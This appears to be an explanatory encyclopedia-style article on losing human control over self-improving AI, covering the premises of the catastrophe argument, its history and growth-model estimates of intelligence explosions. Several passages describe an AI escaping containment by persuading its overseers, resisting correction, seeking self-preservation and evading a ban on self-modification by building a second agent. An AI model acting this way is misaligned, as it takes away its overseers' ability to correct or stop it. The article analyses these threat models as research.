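# Loss of human control over self-improving AI, and the danger to humanity and the biosphere

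## The argument and the terms it uses

Loss of human control over self-improving artificial intelligence is a hypothetical catastrophe in which an AI system able to redesign itself, or to design its successors, escapes the control of the people responsible for it and destroys humanity and much of the living world. The idea dates from the 1960s and for most of its history was discussed mainly by mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, each published an essay on AI systems taking over the work of building AI, and both essays raised the danger of humans losing control.

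The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can improve AI systems in repeated rounds.
2. This can become too fast for people to follow.
3. The resulting system may pursue aims that nobody intended, and may resist correction.
4. It can copy itself to other computers and gain physical means of acting.
5. Humanity and the biosphere would not survive what it then does.

The argument needs all five premises. If premise 1 is false, people build every system themselves, at a pace they set. If premise 3 is false, an enormously capable system does what its owners want. If premise 4 is false, the system may have any aims, but its operators can cut the power. If premise 5 is false, the outcome is a disaster, perhaps the worst in history, but the survivors recover.

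Premise 3 is easy to leave out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, called this omission the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. His example is the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument gives the superintelligence no motive to bake them. Going from "a powerful AI could wipe out humanity" to "it would" skips the same step, and Yudkowsky pointed out that so does predicting that AI will save millions of lives because it could invent the medicines.

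Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this discipline to the whole chain. Each link needs its own evidence, and an exceptional result on a cognitive task is not evidence for later links. The whole chain can't be more probable than its least probable link. Most of the premises are about what can or may happen, so together they establish only that the catastrophe is possible. Anyone who calls it likely has to estimate the probability of every link.

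Premise 2 is a partial exception. Without it, the fast version of the argument fails, but a slower version does not. In the slower version, AI systems improve at a speed people could follow, and people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. This version also relies less on premise 3, since a system need not resist people who have stopped trying to correct it.

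### Where the argument came from

The first two premises come from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He raised the danger only in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

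Good's reasoning does not show that a better machine would lead to an explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the rounds of improvement may slow down instead of speeding up. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. Growth models formalize this question.

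Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued that nobody could count on Good's proviso. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years (he would be surprised, he wrote, to see it before 2005 or after 2030), followed by a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He used a thought experiment to argue that locking the machine up would fail. A person is confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. The prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led the masters to set him free. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and rivals would build machines without them. Both arguments are about whether people could contain such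 a system. Vinge does not explain in either one why it would try to escape, since the prisoner in the thought experiment is human and readers assume he wants to be free. He wrote only briefly about the outcome, saying that physical extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the scariest, given how humans treat animals.

Yudkowsky described a concrete version of the self-improving machine and named it "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes it as a program that starts with minimal intelligence and repeatedly rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until it reasons at a human level or beyond. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought AI systems might pass the human level very quickly by human standards, and considered it cautious to assume that nobody could constrain them by force. On that assumption, safety has to come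 from the goals the designers build in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider public. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* summarises Bostrom and Yudkowsky's shared claim that past a certain threshold the system develops so fast that its creators can no longer change its goals, and that if those goals conflict with human values, the system endangers human existence. This claim combines speed and resistance to correction (premises 2 and 3), and implies that there is a last moment for fixing mistakes, which people might not recognise.

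Good's argument did not address the biosphere, and that worry came largely from writing on self-replicating machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build copies of themselves, and warned that they might outcompete living things if they escaped. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to general readers in 2000 with a magazine essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products might all replicate. Runaway replicators need no intelligence, and assessing their danger requires physical estimates. AI is relevant because it might design or release them.

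The literatures on self-copying and self-improvement both go back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied in the late 1940s how an automaton might assemble another from a supply of loose parts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his conclusion that automata below a critical size can make only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can make others as complex or more so, in a process that can become "explosive". He treated self-copying and self-improvement as one subject, but they later separated, and premises 1 and 4 now rest on quite different evidence.

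### What self-redesign means for present-day AI

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program that edited its own code. The systems that now raise the question work differently. A model like those behind Claude or ChatGPT is a neural network, which consists of a fairly short program and an immense collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what the program does with its input. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by hand. They start with more or less random weights, run the model on examples or tasks, adjust each weight in the direction that improves the result, and repeat this a vast number of times on specialised chips. People in the field call the amount of arithmetic this takes computing power, or compute.

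OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". He compares studying a finished model to neuroscience, in which researchers can work out small mechanisms but cannot fully describe how the whole works. A developer who wants a model to behave differently generally cannot find and change the responsible line of code, because no such line exists. An AI system that tried to improve itself by reading its own weights would meet the same obstacle.

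It has another route, though. Developers now run models as agents, which use tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry a task through many steps without a person approving each one. An agent can do a developer's job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that job into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting what comes back, deciding what to try next). When AI systems do this work, what comes out is a new model with new weights, trained on the company's chips. Self-redesign in this sense is slower and more conspicuous than a program rewriting itself overnight in a basement, and every round costs computing power. It also means that the "self" in self-improvement is loose. The successor is a different system, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will keep its predecessor's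 aims, good or bad. Anthropic counts among its possible futures one in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors. (Misalignment is a difference between what a system in fact pursues and what its developers or users intended.)

### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

The process in premise 1 is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term with at least four meanings. Anthropic's essay uses it strictly, for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Scientific American, reporting on that essay, uses a looser definition that covers systems that build their successors "with little human input". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) requires only that AI systems help to train their successors. Pachocki uses the term similarly, writing of machine intelligence playing a growing role in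 its own development.

The fourth meaning is older and does not depend on how much people help. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) says the system must get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the three levels of his scale. The lowest is software that only alters its own code, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. In weak self-improvement, a system raises its performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, the system also improves its method of improving. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current language models and agents at the weak level, including those that revise their own prompts, stored memories or surrounding code.

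People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. In September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Recursive self-improvement was by then well under way at OpenAI by Willison's definition, but had not begun by Anthropic's.

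Premise 1 requires recursive self-improvement only in the broad sense, in which AI systems repeatedly do the work of making more capable AI systems, with or without human help. Recursive self-improvement is *autonomous* when it no longer needs humans. Neither sense implies acceleration, because progress could also stay steady or fade. Self-sustaining acceleration is the further claim that progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. An "intelligence explosion" is a very rapid rise in machine ability driven by self-improvement. In formal models, it means more specifically growth without limit in finite time.

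### Operational control and how people lose it

Operational control is the practical ability of the responsible people to see what a system does, direct it, correct it and stop it in time. Safety engineers describe control as a loop, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies that description to AI. A controller (a person, a committee, another program) chooses actions using its own model of the process it governs. Actuators carry out the actions and sensors report the effects. The controller may follow a bad rule or have an outdated model, its orders may not arrive, the sensors may miss something important, or everything may work but too late. The system as a whole can also become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. The paper's worked analysis covers a simple loop and leaves out AI systems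 that improve themselves, so its terms are useful here, but it draws no conclusions about such systems.

A board with the legal right to halt a training run has formal authority, but it has effective control only if it learns of the trouble, understands it and can act before the damage is done. OpenAI's statement about who sets priorities and who decides on deployment describes formal authority. It would still be true if the people deciding relied entirely on summaries that AI systems wrote. Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck once AI systems were producing so much of it. A reviewer who falls behind can keep effective control by slowing the work down, but loses it if he approves code he has not read, even though he still has formal authority.

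Premise 2 is at bottom a claim about this kind of strain. Sienicki and Sienicki express it as a capability-control gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where the first term stands for what AI systems can consequentially do at time *t* and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand and yields no numbers. A widening gap need not mean that control has failed, either, since the safeguards may have started with margin to spare, and a gap that stands still may already be too wide.

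Loss of control is the state in which no responsible person or body can direct, correct or stop a system, or could do so only by causing unacceptable harm. Official definitions differ in how much they require. Barrett and colleagues quote two of them. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report describes a scenario in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon before they found a way to shut it down might meet the European definition but would not meet the report's. The clause about unacceptable harm covers a case that both definitions leave unclear, in which operators can shut the system down but dare not, because hospitals and power grids have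 come to depend on it.

People can reach this state suddenly or gradually. In a sudden escape, as Vinge imagined it, a capable system breaks out of its developer's computers and acts before anyone can respond. In a gradual handover, companies and governments delegate decisions to AI systems because the systems make them faster or better. Each delegation may be sensible, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could object or change course. Barrett and colleagues report a second distinction, between active loss of control, where the system's own behaviour undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Sudden escapes are usually active and gradual handovers usually passive, but a system could also subvert its overseers slowly, over years.

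### The three endpoints

Losing control of an AI system is not in itself a permanent catastrophe, since people might regain control or the system might do little harm in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three irreversible outcomes.

*Human extinction* means that no living member of the species remains. An event that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. People live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone arguing that extinction would occur must identify something that would also kill the survivors.

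*Irreversible collapse of civilisation* means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilisation with a future. A severe collapse that lasted centuries would still be reversible if the means of recovery remained.

*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive, possibly in large numbers and in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the future. Delegating many decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way to take them back.

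Permanence is the hard part to establish in the last two cases. It takes a reason why no road back exists, and a long disruption does not provide one. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the routes by which the probability accumulates. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about by AI, *E* the event that at least one of the endpoints occurs, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all of them once *C* has happened. Then

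$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

With invented figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of coming through it would add half a percentage point to the total. The last term covers gradual disempowerment without any disaster. A forecaster who counts only disasters sets this term to zero, knowingly or not.

None of these definitions refers to other species. Premise 5 therefore combines two claims, one about humanity and one about the biosphere, and the first could be true without the second. An engineered disease might kill every human and leave the rainforests standing, whereas machinery that consumed the world's plant life would also kill all humans. Destroying the biosphere is much harder than killing every human, and humanity could be permanently disempowered without either happening.

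## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades, in growth models

Progress can slow down even when every round of self-improvement succeeds, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than AI systems' ability to find them. An intelligence explosion therefore need not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would.

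Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where each catch takes longer because the easiest fish are caught first. In one of his examples, manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years (Moore's law), but the productivity of the research behind those doublings fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace by adding more people and money.

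Whether self-improving AI would fade or speed up depends on how these two forces compare, and growth economists have equations for that.

### Two feedback loops

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build their model in steps, starting with algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If researchers find a way to train an AI model to the same level of ability with half the computing power, *A* doubles. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2 (an OpenAI language model from 2019) at predicting text, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

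Research output is the rate at which *A* improves, written *Ȧ* or d*A*/d*t*. When all researchers are human, this rate depends on how many there are and on *A* itself. The effect of *A* on its own improvement is called the self-feedback loop. It can speed up or slow down improvement, because past discoveries supply tools for later ones but also leave fewer easy discoveries to make.

An elasticity measures the strength of such an effect. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4, a 1% rise in *A* raises research output by only 0.4%. Because output grows more slowly than *A*, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls. That rate stays constant only if the elasticity is exactly one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more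 researchers.

AI adds another loop. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine capability, *C*, and capable AI systems contribute to research alongside people. So a rise in *A* raises *C*, which raises *Ȧ*. This is the core loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. The total is

$$\mathcal{E} = \underbrace{\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}_{\text{self-feedback}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{core loop}}.$$

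With human labour and computing power held fixed, there are three regimes:

- If the total is below one, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, and progress fades.
- If it is exactly one, growth is exponential at a constant rate.
- If it is above one, the growth rate keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

For example, suppose self-feedback is 0.4, 1% more capability raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8%. The total is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. AI systems improving AI systems account for half of that total, but each doubling of *A* still takes about 15% longer than the one before. If the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the total becomes 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and each doubling takes about 8% less time than the one before. Someone watching only the first two or three doublings could easily miss the difference, but the tenth doubling takes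 three and a half times as long as the first in the fading case and about half as long in the accelerating one.

A larger elasticity gives the runaway Good had in mind. Let d*A*/d*t* = *A*^1.5. The time *A* needs to double from a starting value *A*₀ is

$$\int_{A_0}^{2A_0} A^{-1.5}\,dA = \frac{2}{\sqrt{A_0}}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

The next doubling starts from 2*A*₀, so it takes 1/√2, or 0.71, of that time. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 0.71 years, then 0.5, then 0.35. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years. This is the "growth without limit in finite time" of the formal definition. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then, but it can't be used to predict when. Its simplicity also causes an error in the other direction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points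 out that diminishing returns in such power-law models can slow the growth of *A* but never stop it.

Milder assumptions still give fast growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an equation in which the growth rate of software quality is proportional to that quality raised to the power 0.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. The growth rate is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings.

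### Estimates of where the loop stands

To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

$$\text{return to research}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where *R* is total research effort by people, AI systems and experiments.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate assumes that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. A regression of the index on training compute gives 6.5 for the last term, if better algorithms act like extra computing power. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so the loop sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by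 about 15%. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Their estimate of the actual gain is much rougher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below 15%.

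The true figure may be lower than 9%, because the engineers probably overestimated their gain and engineering is only part of research. But 9% is also an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think later points bring larger gains than earlier ones.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the same 9% would exceed. Other evidence raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress.

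Cunningham and colleagues also describe a cross-check that doesn't rely on asking engineers. Older estimates imply that one more index point is equivalent to having roughly 15–30% more copies of the same AI system. The resulting gain to research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. Even at 30%, the share would have to be about half for the gain to reach 15%, and no company publishes its share. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

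Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at where the process is heading instead of where it stands today. He objects to the assumption in most earlier models that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. His model divides AI research into tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of tasks AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of automated workers must wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires a return above one on both.

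He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. He estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates accelerate, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training, so 49% is the chance of acceleration if neither shortage limits progress.

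An earlier estimate also ranges from slowing to accelerating progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated how many times software performance doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At 3, each doubling of performance takes 37% less time than the last, and at 0.7, each takes 35% longer. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson put AI software in general at 1 to 4, then cut that to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. They gave acceleration on fixed hardware a 30–60% chance, assuming AI can already do all AI research and nobody intervenes.

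In these models, software can improve quickly even while self-improvement is fading. With a value of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Delays, limits and several laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same contest with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

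$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi\, a}{\sigma}.$$

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. When the reproduction number is above one, each gain leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. In the earlier example, self-feedback of 0.4 makes *σ* 0.6, so the core loop of 0.4 gives a reproduction number of 0.67 and the core loop of 0.72 gives 1.2.

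The term *χ* covers human review. People can stay involved without lowering *χ* much if they work quickly. A slow review step lowers it, so a company can strengthen the loop by removing that step.

More money and researchers speed up progress in this model but don't change the reproduction number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, and a system that has just crossed it can appear to make ordinary progress for some time.

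Delay limits how fast a self-amplifying process can grow. An improvement helps research only after developers have built it into a trained and tested successor. If that takes time *τ*, the growth rate of the extra gains cannot exceed ln *R*/*τ*, however much research effort goes in. With a reproduction number *R* of 2 and a delay of half a year, the gains double every six months at best. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise finds that a minimum time per generation turns faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth, though still at machine speed.

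Eth and Davidson reply that the cycle can shorten. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fit into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. This requires developers to use part of every efficiency gain to train faster, and no step can have a minimum duration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

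Acceleration can also end by itself. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder without bound as a given approach to AI nears its limits, so the reproduction number eventually drops below one. The capability already gained remains. A new approach can raise the limit and start another burst. His scenarios track the time to two markers, AI with broad human-level competence and AI far beyond it:

| Scenario | Years to human-level AI | Years to far-superhuman AI | Gap in years |
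|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Feedback, always below the threshold | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Briefly above the threshold | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strongly above the threshold | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

These numbers are illustrative. Burtsev set the 24 years to match an expert survey and chose the strength of the feedback to show different patterns, without basing it on direct measurements. The more general result is that feedback shortens the gap between the markers far more than the wait for the first one. A forecast of when human-level AI arrives therefore gives little indication of how long people would have afterwards.

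Finally, the loop can run through several companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and gain another 0.4 from the other's advances through publications, hiring, shared software or access to the other's models. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would find 0.7 and see no sign of the acceleration.

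### What could hold the loop back

The elasticities can change. If AI systems multiply one research input while another stays scarce, the scarce input increasingly limits the pace of research.

The most disputed case is computing power for experiments, because testing ideas takes chips. If thinking can replace experiments, a huge automated workforce can get by on a fixed stock of chips by choosing and designing its experiments better. Otherwise, the workforce has to wait for chips to become available. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above one if staff and computing power can largely replace each other and below one if each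 needs the other.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour can replace computing power depended on how they measured computing power. When they counted raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour can replace it. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year.

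The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If experiments must be nearly full-size, efficiency gains don't allow more of them, because the company uses the same gains to train a bigger model and the experiments grow with it. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This shows that small runs can predict how a known method scales, but it is weaker evidence that they can identify which new method will work at full size.

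Progress can also speed up a lot before a bottleneck stops the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that labour and computing power are mild complements, and calculates that an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. At that limit, a year of progress at the present rate would take about twelve days. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, argue that the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues recommend a direct test, in which research teams would get randomly varied amounts of labour and computing power, but call it expensive.

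Computing power for training is a separate constraint. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped mostly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more chips, and a software-only acceleration stalls. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that help without larger runs.

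Data could also run short. Better training data accounts for part of what counts as algorithmic progress, and some of those gains, such as those from filtering web text, can be made only once. AI systems may be able to produce other kinds of data, including the practice tasks developers now use to train agents.

Human judgement is the bottleneck if AI systems can carry out research but cannot tell which ideas are worth trying. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and people do the remaining tenth at the old pace, the whole goes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a similar reason. Suppose two parts of training each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part becomes free, the total cost falls by half and the spurt is over. It resumes only if AI starts to improve the other part. (In METR's tests,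 agents found cheap improvements quickly and then ran out of them.)

Chips and electricity can speed up the loop or slow it down. The models above hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, but companies with better AI earn or raise more money and buy more chips. This economic loop adds to the software loop, so the two together can pass the threshold when neither does alone. The economic loop is slower because factories and power supplies take time to build. Local opposition can also slow it, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In Burtsev's simulations, infrastructure with eight times the capacity needed for human-level AI never holds progress back. Twice the needed capacity delays only the later, far-superhuman stage, while three-quarters of it delays both that stage and human-level AI.

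### Narrow and broad capability

So far capability has been a single number, but Cunningham and colleagues also split it into *narrow* capability, which is skill at improving AI algorithms, and *broad* capability, which is skill at the other things that matter in the world. Only narrow capability appears in the core loop, so AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while its broad abilities improve at an ordinary pace.

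They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because AI systems improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. It is easy to check whether a change makes training faster, but harder to check whether a system has good judgement in an unfamiliar situation, and the data for teaching such judgement may be scarce. Broad capability can also accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep improving it. If each gain improves it less as *A* rises, a total elasticity above one is not enough for a broad acceleration.

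Taking over the world would need more than skill at optimising training runs, so a narrow acceleration could meet premise 2 without adding support for premise 4, about acting in the physical world. But the acceleration may not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system pursuing narrow goals might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly improve everything else. Even a narrow acceleration may not be harmless, since software is one of the areas where answers are easy to check.

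### Thorstad's objections, tested against the models

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He argues that defenders of this claim have not given good enough reasons to expect such growth, though he does not call it physically impossible. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence.

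Thorstad's objections to two of the best-known defences are persuasive. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation, from a time when the easy discoveries were still available. In the models, it would be a single measurement of an elasticity, taken near the start. Bostrom's defence assumed that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, but the effort behind better chips had grown enormously.

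Thorstad's objections weaken the newer models less, because most of those models already include them. Every model here has a term for ideas getting harder to find, and the outcome depends on whether the core loop outweighs that effect. The history of chips, which Thorstad cites as a warning, suggests that it can. Over the 43 years in his example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. Although research got much harder, each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of output. If research effort had grown in step with the chips, as it would in a closed loop, progress would have sped up. Eth and Davidson calculate a similar ratio for computing hardware, 5 to 7, though they warn that it may be too high because manufacturers also learned from practice.

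Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is the strongest of the five. One part of the process that is hard to improve is enough to end an acceleration, and the evidence on experiments does not rule out such a bottleneck. But Thorstad gives no reason to think it would end the acceleration at a low level of capability.

Everyone in this debate agrees that physical limits exist, but Eth and Davidson doubt that they lie just above human ability. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 30. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. However, the estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain.

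Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The Epoch index also rises by a roughly constant number of points each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. Linear gains could still be enough for acceleration, because the size of a point on a scale is arbitrary. They would be enough if each point raised research productivity by 15% or more. Thorstad's objection does defeat arguments that assume machines get smarter in proportion to the speed of their chips.

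Thorstad's remaining objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This applies fully to the hypothesis as he defines it, and the calibrations don't provide such evidence. They estimate whether growth would accelerate, using data too poor to settle even that, and they don't establish that it would continue over orders of magnitude. Smaller claims need less evidence, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) make one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guess that a software-driven explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but defends the possibility of rapid gains large enough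 to matter for safety.

Thorstad also argues that the case for catastrophe is weaker without an intelligence explosion. If powerful AI emerges slowly, competitors and governments have time to react, and it is harder to explain how one system could dominate the rest. If the AI is less than godlike, those who predict catastrophe have to show in detail how it would use hacking, money, influence or weapons to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. A burst that packed several years of progress into one would remove much of the time to react but would not make the system godlike.

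## Theoretical arguments that a self-redesigning system would escape human direction

The theoretical case for premise 3, that an AI system may pursue unintended aims and resist correction, starts from the fact that most plans go better if whoever carries them out stays in operation, keeps the same aim and has ample resources. A machine could therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it one. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or has a will to live.

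### Instrumental convergence

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro asked whether a system would still behave as people intended after redesigning itself many times. He argued that self-improvement would push systems towards the behaviour of the rational agent in economic theory, and that they would come to seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he added that almost all of them would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from modification.

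Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that appears unless designers explicitly counteract it, which leaves open the possibility of preventing it. But he thought that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was hopeless. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the site Self-Aware Systems, he imagined giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code. The system could get around this by building a second agent to run the improved program, or by adding a new layer of software on top of the old one and changing only that.

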